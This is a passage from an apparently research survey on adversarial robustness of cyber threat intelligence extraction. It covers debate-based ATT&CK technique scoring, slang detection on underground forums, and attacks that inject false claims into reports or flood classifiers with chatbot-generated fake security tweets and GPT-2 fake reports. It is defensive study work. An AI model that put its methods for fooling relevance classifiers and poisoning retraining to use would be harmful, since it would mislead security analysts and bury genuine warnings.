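Suppose two experts propose keylogging because PaleHeron "keeps a copy of everything staff type". A supporting argument based on that phrase has a strength of 0.8. Another, based on the program later sending the copy to its server, has a strength of 0.5. An opposing argument, that the copy might consist of saved documents, has a strength of 0.4. Then S = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, A = 0.4 and the score is 0.75, so ARBITRA accepts the technique.

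Arguments can also oppose each other. If an expert answers the objection with an argument of strength 0.5, the objection's strength drops from 0.4 to 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the score rises to 0.85.

A false claim should score lower. Suppose an adversary adds "PaleHeron is also believed to steal browser passwords". One expert might support the technique with a strength of 0.3 because the report mentions it, while another opposes it with 0.7 because no passage describes such a theft. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.3, and ARBITRA rejects the technique.

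With a threshold of 0.5, the rule accepts a technique when its combined support is stronger than the combined opposition. If the two are equal, the score is exactly 0.5. Jin and Shin's description requires a score above the threshold, but their pseudocode also accepts a score equal to it.

In one example, a report on the Horabot malware campaign, two experts proposed DLL side-loading, in which a legitimate program loads a malicious library. The third falsely argued that the report contained no evidence for it. Another expert countered this argument, and the technique ended with a score of 0.912. The experts proposed 29 techniques in total. ARBITRA's precision of 0.947 and recall of 0.720 imply that it returned 19 techniques, of which 18 were correct, and missed 7 of the 25 true ones.

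Discussing each disputed technique slows ARBITRA down. It took a median of 146 seconds per report, compared with 41 seconds for GPT-5.5, but its output cost less because its models are cheaper.

### What the three alterations did

For the robustness test, Jin and Shin altered the 31 TRAM2 reports that they had kept out of training. A language model wrote the changes:

- In the cue-removing paraphrase, it rewrote the labelled sentences so that they described the same behaviour with weaker keywords and tool names.
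- For conflicting claims, it added statements in an analyst's style that credited the attackers with techniques missing from the correct answers.
- For the third version, sentences from unrelated TRAM2 reports appeared among the report's own.

The paraphrase is a suppression attack, and the other two are injection attacks. Jin and Shin describe their work as the first to define adversaries for ATT&CK extraction and alter full reports accordingly, although Santagati had already made character-level changes to whole reports in 2024.

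Each cell gives precision and recall, averaged over the reports:

| System | Original | Paraphrase | Conflicting claims | Unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.317 / 0.322 | 0.285 / 0.251 | 0.289 / 0.302 | 0.284 / 0.284 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 / 0.510 | 0.328 / 0.457 | 0.284 / 0.461 | 0.286 / 0.446 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.335 / 0.561 | 0.320 / 0.511 | 0.266 / 0.512 | 0.278 / 0.504 |
| One model fine-tuned on labels only | 0.676 / 0.530 | 0.655 / 0.510 | 0.600 / 0.557 | 0.596 / 0.533 |
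| ARBITRA's quoting expert alone | 0.605 / 0.500 | 0.633 / 0.495 | 0.543 / 0.503 | 0.502 / 0.517 |
| ARBITRA | 0.722 / 0.635 | 0.696 / 0.545 | 0.662 / 0.576 | 0.657 / 0.551 |

Conflicting claims lowered GPT-5.5's precision from 0.335 to 0.266 and ARBITRA's from 0.722 to 0.662. These losses are almost equal in percentage points, at 6.9 and 6.0, though Jin and Shin emphasise the relative losses of 20.6% and 8.3%. Unrelated passages lowered ARBITRA's precision by slightly more points than GPT-5.5's.

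ARBITRA clearly did better on the number of wrong techniques per correct one, which is closer to what an analyst would notice. By a rough calculation from the averages, this ratio rose under conflicting claims from about 2.0 to 2.8 for GPT-5.5 and from about 0.4 to 0.5 for ARBITRA.

It is less clear that the arguments provide this protection. The single model fine-tuned only on labels lost 11% of its precision under conflicting claims, not much more than ARBITRA. When Jin and Shin ran ARBITRA with three experts that weren't fine-tuned, its precision fell from 0.348 to 0.286, an 18% loss similar to those of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from training on TRAM2's own labels, and arguments between models that weren't fine-tuned added none.

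Training the experts on TRAM2 made ARBITRA perform worse on a third collection, CTIBench-ATE, which covers 115 techniques. ARBITRA reached an F1 of 0.360 with the trained experts and 0.647 with untrained ones. Jin and Shin explain that the trained experts tend not to return techniques they didn't learn. A security team that wants to find any technique in ATT&CK would have to choose between the trained version, which resists false claims, and the untrained version, which recognises more techniques.

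When the reports were paraphrased, GPT-5.5's recall fell from 0.561 to 0.511 and ARBITRA's from 0.635 to 0.545. ARBITRA still found the largest share of the true techniques, but its recall fell 14% in relative terms, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for the single fine-tuned model. Its lead over the fine-tuned model shrank from 10.5 percentage points to 3.5.

The injection tests make the paraphrase results harder to interpret. Neither injection method was meant to change the sentences that supported the true techniques, yet GPT-5.5's recall fell to 0.512 under conflicting claims and 0.504 with unrelated passages, as large a drop as under paraphrase. ARBITRA's recall fell by 5.9 and 8.4 points in the same tests, compared with 9.0 under paraphrase. The causes could differ, since the added text may have distracted the models in a way that a paraphrase wouldn't. But much of the loss may come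 from any disturbance to a long report and have little to do with missing keywords. A paraphrase that kept all the keywords would have tested this.

Chance may explain some of the differences too. If the change in recall varied between reports with a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% margin of error for 31 reports would be about 1.96 × 0.2 / √31 ≈ 0.07, which is larger than GPT-5.5's loss of 0.05 but smaller than ARBITRA's 0.09. Jin and Shin did not report how much the change varied between reports. They ran ARBITRA's test five times on the original reports and found a standard deviation of 0.015 in F1, but gave no corresponding figure for the altered reports.

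GPT-5.5 is the newest model in their comparison and has since been superseded, so its losses may not apply to current models.

### A technique that no expert proposed

ARBITRA resists false claims better than paraphrases because of the order of its steps. Let C be all the techniques that at least one expert proposed and Y the true ones. The final list contains only members of C, so

recall ≤ |C ∩ Y| / |Y|

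The report about PaleHeron supports five techniques. If all three experts overlook T1204.002, where a user opens a malicious file, recall can't exceed 0.8. The missed technique is never argued about, and lowering the threshold only admits more of the techniques already under discussion. A false technique, however, has to be in C to do any harm, so the later step has a chance to reject it.

Using three experts reduces the risk of missing a technique. If each expert misses it with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others, all three miss it with a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027. If a paraphrase raises each expert's probability to 0.5, the probability that all three miss it rises to 0.125. All three probably miss the same technique more often than this, because they are similar models reading the same text.

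A paraphrase can also cause true techniques to be rejected even when some of the experts find them. In the same example, the chance that all three agree falls from 0.7³ = 0.343 to 0.125, so more true techniques are argued over, and the weaker wording leaves less to quote in their support. Jin and Shin emphasise the techniques that no expert proposed, but rejection seems to matter too, since ARBITRA's recall fell by 9.0 points while its three experts on their own lost 0.5, 2.3 and 7.9. Counting the true techniques in C before and after the paraphrase would separate the two causes.

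ARBITRA's discussion among several arguments missed fewer techniques in the paraphrased reports than a single judgment did. When Jin and Shin replaced the discussion with a single GPT-4o-mini call that judged each technique, recall fell from 0.545 to 0.440, while precision rose slightly to 0.720. The single judge erred mostly by rejecting true techniques.

### Whether the correct answers stayed correct

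The recall scores under paraphrase are fair only if the rewritten sentences still support their original labels. Jin and Shin instructed the paraphrasing model to preserve the behaviour each sentence described, but they report no human check that it did.

The analysts who labelled reports for *CTI2TTP* often disagreed about sentences that implied a technique without naming the mechanism, such as a description of what a persistence method achieves. Paraphrases that remove cues are likely to produce many such sentences.

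The TRAM2 annotators often missed paraphrased techniques, so an LLM that correctly recognises one in the original text gets a false positive. This probably lowers the precision of GPT-5.5 more than that of models trained to imitate the annotators. GPT-5.5's precision for techniques was 0.648 on AnnoCTR, nearly twice as high as on TRAM2, although AnnoCTR covers more techniques. The missing labels also affect the test with unrelated passages, because Jin and Shin inserted only unlabelled sentences, some of which may describe techniques that the annotators overlooked.

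Language models wrote all the alterations and the justifications used to train ARBITRA's experts. If the same model or a closely related one wrote both, the altered text may have resembled the experts' training data more closely than a human adversary's writing would.

The adversary in this test also never sees the result of an alteration, so it can't adapt to the defence. Tests like this usually make a defence look stronger than it would against an attacker who can run a copy of it and revise the text. With unrelated passages, the quoting expert's recall rose slightly but its precision fell by 17%, which Jin and Shin attribute to genuine-looking phrases in those passages. This suggests that requiring a quotation gives little protection when the false material contains something to quote.

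### Checking each behaviour against its definition

*CTI2TTP*, which Jin and Shin call by its earlier name, TTPrint, also proposes techniques first and verifies them afterwards, but it works on smaller pieces of text. An LLM breaks the report into single behaviours, such as "PaleHeron records what the user types". A simple program without a language model then finds the passage of up to five sentences that best matches each behaviour, by counting shared words and phrases and giving less weight to common ones. The LLM proposes five different techniques for each behaviour, then compares each proposal with the passage and with ATT&CK's official definition. The system keeps those that receive a confidence of at least 0.7.

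The official definition should help with paraphrases, because the LLM can compare meanings instead of recalling a catalogue entry from a few familiar words. The supporting evidence in *CTI2TTP* comes only from ordinary reports. On a new collection of 150 reports, the system reached an F1 of 87.4% with GPT-4o, compared with 58.0% for a single prompt that asked the same model to reason step by step. Its proposals included 97.1% of the true techniques, but the verification step wrongly rejected 24 true ones. One was process injection, where malicious code runs inside another program, and the selected passage didn't mention that other program.

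In the ablation without verification, precision fell from 82.2% to 55.6%, as expected, but recall also fell by 16 points. Removing a filter can't by itself make a system find fewer techniques. The version without verification kept only proposals above a minimum confidence, which may have excluded some true techniques. *CTI2TTP* gives a different explanation, that the official definitions help with borderline cases.

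The high score also depends heavily on the model. F1 was 71.1% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 but 61.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower than the 68.0% from a single prompt. Gemini gave its proposals high confidence, so 38.5% passed the confidence threshold, compared with 15.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Raising the threshold to 0.85 brought Gemini's F1 to 70.9%. A confidence of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing in every model, which is the calibration problem that Mezzi and colleagues measured in GPT-4o.

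Jin and Shin rebuilt the system from its published prompts and got an F1 of only 0.494 on TRAM2 with GPT-4o. TRAM2's missing labels explain part of the gap. The prompts may also contribute, because they ask only for parent techniques, while almost half of the labels in the TRAM2 test set are sub-techniques. Neither paper tests the system on adversarially altered reports.

### Reading several reports on the same attack

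Rewriting one report doesn't change what other companies publish about the same attack, so using several reports can keep a technique from being missed, much as repeated mentions do for a malware name. Different writing styles help, since one writer may use the keyword that another avoids.

Haque and colleagues tested this idea on unaltered reports by combining all the techniques a method found in any report about the same campaign. Across eight ways of using Llama 3.1 8B, the median F1 was 60.1% for the combined results, compared with 47.7% in earlier tests on single reports. F1 rose from 56.8% to 65.2% for the rule-based pipelines but fell from 59.3% to 41.5% for the trained classifiers. These comparisons are weak because the single-report scores come from TRAM2 and AnnoCTR, while the combined scores come from a different set of reports. The classifiers may have scored lower only because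 the new reports were unlike their training data. The paper also reports the precision of the rule-based pipelines inconsistently, with a median of 59% in one place and no false positives in another.

The results within each campaign are more useful. Recall rose steeply over the first five to ten reports, and for LLMs it eventually reached 0.75 to 0.87, depending on the campaign. But Haque and colleagues added the reports in order of how many correct techniques each contributed. A security team doesn't know that order in advance, so it would probably need more reports to reach the same recall.

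Missing even a small share of techniques can leave out a larger share of the recommended security measures. Haque and colleagues linked each technique to the measures that protect against it. The best method still missed about 10% of the techniques, which left out 23% of the recommended measures.

Combining reports helps against suppression but makes injection easier, because a false technique extracted from any one report enters the combined list. If each of ten reports independently has a 5% chance of leading an extractor to the same false technique, the technique appears in the combined list 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of the time. A team could require at least two reports to support each technique, but it would then lose any true technique that appears in only one report.

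## Slang and coded language in underground forums

Several companies may report on the same intrusion, but a forum advertisement is often the only text about the thing it offers. It can also defeat an extractor without any rewriting, because forum members write for each other in words that outsiders may not know. Suppose PaleHeron's author posts this:

> New parrot, fud, Windows, PM

A forum post might offer a "fud parrot". "Parrot" is slang invented for this example, meaning a keylogger, which repeats whatever the user types. "Fud" is real slang for "fully undetectable", a claim that virus scanners won't notice the program. Buyers would understand the offer at once, but a relevance classifier trained on news might take the post for one about pets.

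### Why forum text is hard to extract from

In *Reading Thieves' Cant*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018) studied 375,993 threads posted on four underground forums between 2008 and 2016. Three of the forums dealt in hacking and stolen data, and the fourth, Silk Road, mainly in drugs. Many of the slang terms they found are ordinary words with a second meaning. For example, "rat", which appeared in 9,445 threads, stands for remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a computer from elsewhere. An extractor has to distinguish the two meanings to find those threads without also flagging posts about rodents.

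Abbreviations and deliberate misspellings made up the largest group, at 910 of the 3,462 terms. The vocabulary also kept changing, with about 25 new terms a month on Hack Forums, one of the four forums.

Other forums mix languages. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026) collected 18 years of posts from an invite-only forum where people write in Russian and English. About 80% of the paragraphs they kept were in Russian, and at most 30% of posters wrote in both languages. They sorted the text into topics and found 306 Russian topics with no related English one, so an extractor that processes only English would miss those discussions.

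Machine translation helps, although it can get slang wrong. Mischinger and colleagues got their best results by translating everything into English and grouping similar paragraphs with a general English language model. Even then, about 55% of the paragraphs fitted into no group, compared with 59% for a multilingual model on the original text and 69% for an English model specialised in security.

Filters may remove short posts before analysis begins. Mischinger and colleagues removed fragments with fewer than five spaces and 30 characters, unless they were thread titles. The advertisement for the "parrot" has four spaces and 28 characters, so this filter would have removed it if it had been the body of a post.

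### Habit, concealment and evasion

A forum member might write "parrot" because everyone else there does, to hide the topic from moderators and police, or to make language software misread the post. The text is the same in all three cases, so someone reading an archive of posts can't tell which reason applies.

Habit probably explains a lot of slang. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, point out that "pot" may be the ordinary word for marijuana among people who discuss drugs. Other users of a drug forum might suspect someone who always wrote "marijuana" of being an undercover police officer. Some of the terms Yuan and colleagues list are just product names, such as "athena" for a kit that controls infected computers.

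Some evidence suggests that people use slang to conceal what they mean. Yuan and colleagues note that drug traffickers have long used code words to confuse federal agents. Using their list of slang, they found 675 threads related to crime on Reddit, a public discussion site that prohibits criminal dealing. In 48.3% of the threads with slang, the plain word for the category (such as "drug") never appeared, which they interpret as intent to hide the meaning. But a person who says "rat" out of habit has no reason to add "remote access trojan" either, so habit could explain the figure equally well.

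Evidence that anyone chooses slang to defeat language software is weaker still. The simplest such software is a list of banned words, and Zhu and colleagues say that when a platform bans a word, users notice and invent another. For trained models, they had no data in which people used euphemisms only to escape detection, and they didn't know whether the people in their data were trying to avoid it.

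Zhu and colleagues measured whether euphemisms lower a sentence's score on Google's Perspective API, a program that rates how toxic a comment seems. Replacing drug names with euphemisms reduced the average score from 0.209 to 0.178. For words about sex, the average fell from 0.612 to 0.522, and for weapons it hardly changed. A euphemism can therefore make a post slightly less conspicuous to a classifier, whether or not the author intended it.

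Spellings such as "li0n", with a zero for the o, are more suggestive of deliberate evasion because an exact search for "lion" misses them. Yuan and colleagues found "li0n" used as the name of a crypter, a tool that disguises malware. But hackers have written this way for decades for style. Better evidence would be a community that changed its wording soon after a platform changed its filter, while a similar community without the filter kept the old words. Neither study includes this comparison.

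The reason forum users write in slang matters to defenders. Slang used out of habit can last for years, so software can learn it from old posts, but someone trying to evade the software will change the wording again once it learns the current terms.

### How software detects a second meaning

A person who doesn't know the slang can often guess it from the surrounding words, and software can do something similar. First it counts which words occur near "parrot" in ordinary text and on the forum. Then it compares the forum pattern with the patterns of other words in ordinary text. In this invented example only four nearby words count, and each row adds up to 1:

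| Word and source | cage | talk | install | password |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "parrot", forum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| "parrot", ordinary text | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "printer", ordinary text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "keylogger", ordinary text | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A common measure of the difference between two such rows is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P, Q) = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) / q(w))

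Here p(w) is the share of the nearby word w in the forum row and q(w) is its share in the row being compared. The result is 0 if the rows are identical and grows as they diverge. The divergence between "parrot" on the forum and "parrot" in ordinary text is 1.57, which is large, so the software flags the word. The forum's "parrot" diverges from "printer" by 0.36 and from "keylogger" by only 0.03, so it probably means a keylogger. *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums* (2020) takes this approach, representing words as probability distributions and mapping each coded word to a "clean" one.

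Cantreader, a program by Yuan and colleagues, compares word vectors. It builds on Word2Vec, a small neural network that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. The researchers couldn't train one network on forum text and another on ordinary text, because each training run starts from random numbers and produces vectors that aren't comparable with those from other runs. When they trained Word2Vec twice on the same text, the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors was only 0.49.

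They solved this with a single network that has two inputs for every word, one for each collection of text. Both inputs feed the same prediction step, which makes the resulting vectors comparable. When they gave this network the same text twice, the average similarity rose to 0.98. They then replaced five words in one copy with five others to simulate code words, and the similarities for the replacements fell to between 0.45 and 0.67.

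A word can be used very differently on Silk Road and Reddit without being slang. On Reddit, "damage" often appears in discussions of computer games, so its ordinary use on Silk Road looks unusual. Cantreader therefore also compares each word's use on Reddit with its use on Wikipedia, and rejects words whose use on Reddit is unusual. A classifier then estimates the category of each remaining word, such as drug or software, followed by narrower categories if the evidence allows.

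Cantreader's cut-off is the mean similarity minus 1.65 standard deviations, calculated separately for words with few and many dictionary meanings. If the similarities follow a normal distribution, about 5% of words fall below this line however much slang a forum contains, so the number of terms Cantreader finds is a poor measure of how common slang is. The published cut-offs also don't fit the published example of "popcorn", slang for marijuana. Its similarity between Silk Road and Reddit is 0.256, which is above the cut-offs of 0.094 to 0.214 for that comparison, so Cantreader would have missed the word unless the figures come from different training runs.

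### Where the comparison fails

Rare words are the most obvious problem because they provide too few examples to infer a meaning reliably. If 45 of 100 words near "parrot" are "install", the standard error of that share is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.05. With only four nearby words, it would be about 0.25, too large to tell whether "parrot" means a keylogger or a printer. Cantreader considers only words that occur in at least 20 different contexts in both the forum text and the ordinary text. It doesn't count copies of the same post, because members often quote each other. A new slang word that appears in four new contexts a month would go unexamined for five months.

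Cantreader would exclude the invented word "PaleHeron" even if it appeared in a thousand threads, because it has no ordinary meaning to compare. Yuan and colleagues have a second method for invented words, which finds the 40 words with the most similar vectors on the forum. If at least five of them are on a list of 200 known slang terms, the program flags the new word and gives it their most common category. It flagged 522 words this way, and a manual check confirmed 478. But the new word must still occur often, and someone must already have verified slang terms with similar vectors.

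Mischinger and colleagues group whole paragraphs and list the words typical of each group, so a slang term doesn't need an ordinary meaning for their method to work. Their program connected "hvnc", a tool for secretly using someone else's computer, with "desktop", "login" and "rat". Public sources already described all of their published examples, which also include LockBit, a well-known ransomware. The meanings were therefore easy to check, but the examples don't show how well the method works on slang that nobody outside the forum has explained.

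Small communities are difficult for either method. Mischinger and colleagues required at least 24 paragraphs to form a group, and they acknowledge that some groups have too little text for precise keywords. Their keyword lists also treat "keilogger" and "keylogger" as unrelated. A closed forum with a few hundred posts could have many words of its own but too few examples of each.

### What the slang detectors achieved

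Yuan and colleagues tested Cantreader on 774 known slang terms, and it found 598 of them, a recall of 77%. They took the terms from a list by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and a research list of criminal products, keeping only those used as slang in the forum threads they studied. To estimate precision, they checked 200 of the other terms Cantreader flagged and confirmed 182, or 91%.

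They also say that a quarter of the threads contained slang, but this figure is doubtful. They got it by dividing 376,989 by 1,497,735, and 376,989 is exactly the sum of the thread counts they give for the four forums. The quarter may therefore be the share of all the processed text that came from the forums.

Zhu and colleagues detect euphemisms differently, starting from plain words that a moderator already knows. They hide each of these words wherever it occurs and ask a BERT model, after further training on the same posts, to fill the gap. "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about almost anything, so the program keeps a sentence only if one of the known words is among BERT's first five guesses. For every candidate word c, it then adds up the probabilities that BERT gives c in the remaining sentences:

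weight(c) = Σ h(c, m)

Here h(c, m) is the probability that c fills the gap in sentence m. The words with the highest weights are the suspected euphemisms. Other classifiers then guess which plain word each confirmed euphemism stands for:

| Topic | Posts | Correct in top 10 | Correct in top 100 | Right meaning ranked first | Right by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 50% | 36% | 20% | 3% |
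| Weapons | 310,898 | 40% | 20% | 33% | 11% |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 70% | 19% | 32% | 8% |

These results are well above chance, but an analyst would still have to check every suggestion. New words are again a problem because the program can suggest only words in BERT's fixed vocabulary. In a preliminary test on hate speech, the program produced many false matches, perhaps because people use slurs more loosely than they use names for drugs.

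When Zhu and colleagues ran Cantreader on their drug posts, none of its first ten suggestions was correct and only 10 of its first 100 were. They couldn't reproduce its published results even after contacting its developers, and they found that it depended heavily on its settings. Yuan and colleagues had counted any slang that a person could confirm as correct, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted only words on the DEA's list. Zhu and colleagues also examined ten supposed errors by their own program and considered only five to be real, since the list was incomplete. Scores against such a list are therefore likely to be too low, though probably not by enough to explain a drop from 91% to 10%.

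### Language models on forum text

A language model may cope better with slang if its training includes such text. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DarkBERT*, continued the training of RoBERTa on more than 5 gigabytes of English text from the dark web, the part of the internet that needs special software such as Tor to reach. They tested the resulting model, DarkBERT, as a relevance classifier on 1,873 threads from RaidForums, a large hacking forum. Two analysts had marked 249 of them as noteworthy, because they offered stolen company data, for example, or malware aimed at widely used software:

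| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.551 | 0.199 | 0.269 |
| RoBERTa | 0.290 | 0.179 | 0.214 |
| DarkBERT | 0.759 | 0.431 | 0.529 |

The extra training more than doubled RoBERTa's F1, but DarkBERT still missed more than half of the noteworthy threads. Unfamiliar slang may not be the only reason. The analysts' definition of "noteworthy" emphasised large companies and public institutions, so classifying a thread correctly also depended on how important the victim was.

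DarkBERT had less of an advantage at finding words for drugs. On Zhu and colleagues' data, 60% of its first ten suggestions were correct, compared with 40% for a BERT model trained on Reddit posts about drugs. Among the first 50, 42% of DarkBERT's suggestions were correct and 52% of the Reddit model's. Jin and colleagues explain that the list of correct answers comes mainly from the ordinary web. It leaves out "champagne" and "Tesla", which are common drug names on the dark web, so DarkBERT lost points for suggesting newer slang that wasn't on the list.

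LLMs were trained on far more slang than these models. *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)* (2024) used one to summarise more than 700 daily conversations from three cybercrime forums, XSS, Exploit and RAMP, and extract specific information from them. It concludes that LLMs can do this effectively. However, whole conversations are easier to interpret than single advertisements because replies may explain what the first post left out.

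Extracting attack techniques from forum threads is less certain. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) compared an LLM system with LADDER, one of the older extractors that Santagati attacked with altered characters. On labelled threat reports from AnnoCTR, the LLM system found 46.4% of the techniques and LADDER 15.8%, both with a precision of about 19%. The two systems then processed 100 forum threads that had no expert labels:

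| System | Techniques per report | Techniques per forum thread |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER | 7.58 | 0.50 |
| LLM system | 23.61 | 19.96 |

LADDER found almost nothing in the threads, as expected if it depends on the wording of professional reports. The LLM system returned nearly as many techniques per thread as per report. It may have recognized techniques from descriptions that LADDER missed, or it may list about 20 techniques for any text about hacking. Even if its precision on the threads were still 19%, only about 4 of the 20 would be correct.

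### Whether old posts predict new ones

Most of these scores come from archived posts, and they probably overstate how well the software would do on future ones. The test of DarkBERT used cross-validation, which splits a collection into parts and tests on each part after training on the rest. Unless the collection is split by date, the same new slang can occur in both the training and the test data, which inflates scores just as repeated names do in NER. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues trained a system on earlier posts and tested it on later ones, which would be the obvious way to measure how much performance drops.

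Some slang lasts, such as "ccs" for credit cards, which appeared throughout the eight years that Yuan and colleagues studied. But at 25 new terms a month on Hack Forums alone, a fixed list would lack about 300 terms after a year. Suppose a detector recognises 77% of the slang in use, and new terms that it doesn't know replace a tenth of the slang each year. After three years it would recognise 0.77 × 0.9³ ≈ 56%. Regular retraining would recover part of the loss, once the new terms had occurred often enough to learn.

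Deliberate changes could come faster, but replacing one word isn't enough to defeat a method that relies on context. If PaleHeron's author switched from "parrot" to "kettle" but still wrote that it records everything the user types, the surrounding words would expose the new name. An adversary would have to change the context too, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the intended readers might then not understand the text. They therefore expect their method to be moderately resilient, but they had no data from people trying to evade it, so they couldn't test this.

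Sellers who want new customers have to explain the product somewhere in words that strangers can follow, which limits how much coded language they can use. "New kettle, PM" would attract few buyers who didn't already know what "kettle" meant. This limits regular partners much less, because they can agree on a word once and never explain it again. Such groups also write the least text for software to learn from.

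## Fabricated threat text, flooding and corrupted retraining

Besides withholding information through coded language, an adversary can publish so much false text that nobody reaches the true part. Suppose a researcher posts that PaleHeron sends its recordings to 192.0.2.44. PaleHeron's author can't delete the post, but can surround it with hundreds of others about threats that don't exist. The relevance classifier accepts the false posts, and analysts run out of time before they reach the genuine one. The classifier may then be retrained on any false posts the analysts approve.

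This is injection, because the software accepts something false, but it can have the same result as suppression. False posts can also undermine a genuine warning directly. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (Khurana, Mittal and Joshi, 2018) describes three kinds of lie. An adversary can invent a flaw in a program so that defenders look for it, misdescribe a real flaw so that they guard against the wrong attack, or deny that a real flaw exists. A post that called 192.0.2.44 a harmless update server would be a denial, and software that weighs sources against each other would trust the genuine post less. The adversary writes the whole text here, whereas Jin and Shin inserted false claims into genuine reports.

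### Fake reports from GPT-2

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 technical reports about attacking groups. They then gave the model the first sentence of a genuine text, and it wrote a continuation. One of its texts described APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group, as Russian and based in Moscow.

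Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 28 genuine and 28 generated texts:

| | Judged true | Judged fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine texts | 206 | 74 |
| Generated texts | 220 | 60 |

The paper gives the participants' accuracy as 36.8% and calls it worse than chance, but its own counts give (206 + 60) / 560 = 47.5%, about what guessing would produce. The participants called most of the texts true (76%), whether or not they were genuine.

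The participants weren't allowed to search the web, although a search would have exposed the claim about APT41 in seconds. The experiment shows that experts can't identify fakes by reading alone, but not how well analysts do when they check facts. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) repeats the finding and notes the small number of participants. The fakes that participants recognised had more language errors than the others, but newer models rarely make such errors.

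Ranade and colleagues also fed a generated text about the SolarWinds campaign to an extractor that builds a knowledge graph, a database of things and the links between them. The extractor recorded "clicks an icon" and "connect the service" as attack methods used in the campaign. A query for SolarWinds methods returned four answers, two from genuine reports and two from the fake. An analyst searching for campaigns that relied on a victim clicking an icon would have found SolarWinds.

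This was a single worked example, so it doesn't show how often such an attack succeeds. An analyst would also probably find "connect the service" an odd entry. The paper warns that an adversary could go further by choosing the names and addresses in the fake text to suit a particular aim.

### Fake tweets and the relevance classifier

Shafee and colleagues tested the whole process, from acceptance to retraining, on a much larger scale (figures are from their January 2026 revision). They started with 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018, of which people had labelled 11,074 as security-related. They used a chatbot to rewrite each of these 11,074 as a text about something else that kept the style and a few typical words of a security post. To give an invented example, a garden centre might announce that it has "patched" its ponds and include a reference number formatted like one for a software vulnerability.

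They also made fakes from 2,000 passages of AnnoCTR, the collection of threat reports described earlier. Of these, 1,500 were about as long as a tweet and 500 had between 256 and 1,000 characters.

The main target was a small neural network built to recognise security tweets. Dionísio, Alves and colleagues (2019), in *Cyberthreat Detection from Twitter using Deep Neural Networks*, described an earlier version, and the same group published the target version in 2020. Shafee and colleagues also asked two general models, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5-mini, to classify the fakes. Both have since been superseded. The table gives the share of fakes that each classifier accepted, before and after the researchers refined their instructions to the chatbot:

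| Classifier | Tweets, first version | Tweets, refined | AnnoCTR, refined | Longer AnnoCTR passages, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised classifier | 87% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 51% | 75% | 81% | 76% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 51% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

For comparison, the 2019 version of the specialised classifier accepted only about 9% of ordinary irrelevant tweets. The refinement targeted the specialised classifier but raised ChatGPT-4o's acceptance rate by 24 percentage points. An adversary who tests fakes on one model may therefore get better results on others too. The first version had already exceeded the planned stopping point of 80% acceptance, so it is unclear why refinement continued.

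The 97% for tweets excludes the least convincing fakes. Three security professionals each read a third of the chatbot's 11,074 texts and together rejected 1,340 that didn't resemble security writing. The classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734, or 97%. That is 85% of all the texts, a figure that also appears in the paper. An adversary could discard weak fakes in the same way, so 97% is a fair figure for hand-selected texts, but 85% is closer to the yield of the whole process.

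The review may also have inflated the acceptance rates. Shafee and colleagues found that early versions of the fakes often contained real security information, so they changed the instructions to prevent this. But they asked the reviewers only whether a text resembled security writing, and did not check that the information was gone. If a fake still described a real flaw, the reviewers would have kept it, and a classifier would have been right to accept it.

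They also report a result that is hard to reconcile with these figures. When they mixed the 11,074 genuine security tweets with 5,000 ordinary irrelevant texts and 5,000 fakes, the specialised classifier separated the genuine tweets from the rest hardly better than chance. If it performs about as well as its predecessor on ordinary text, it should accept about 94% of the genuine tweets and about 53% of the rest, the average of 9% for the irrelevant texts and 97% for the fakes. A classifier that guessed would accept the same share of the genuine tweets as of the rest.

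All of these tests measure whether a classifier recognises a text's topic, not whether the text is true. Even a perfect relevance classifier would accept a false post claiming that PaleHeron uses 198.51.100.7, because the post is on topic.

### How a flood hides a true indicator

How much a flood hides depends on how many items analysts can check. Suppose 40 genuine items a day pass the classifier, and the analysts have time for 60. An adversary adds 200 fakes, and the classifier accepts 194 of them (97%). The analysts now face 234 items and can read only 26%. If they choose at random, they will see about 10 of the 40 genuine items, and the post about 192.0.2.44 will probably go unread even though the software processed it correctly. Starting with the most severe threats may not help, because the adversary can claim the highest severity in every fake.

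Shafee and colleagues tried two more ways to produce large numbers of texts, both based on genuine tweets. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, paraphrased each security tweet ten times, and a simple program replaced names with others of the same type:

| Kind of text | Number | Accepted by the specialised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes on other topics, after review | 9,734 | 97% |
| Paraphrased security tweets | 110,740 | 88% |
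| Security tweets with names replaced | 23,547 | 82% |

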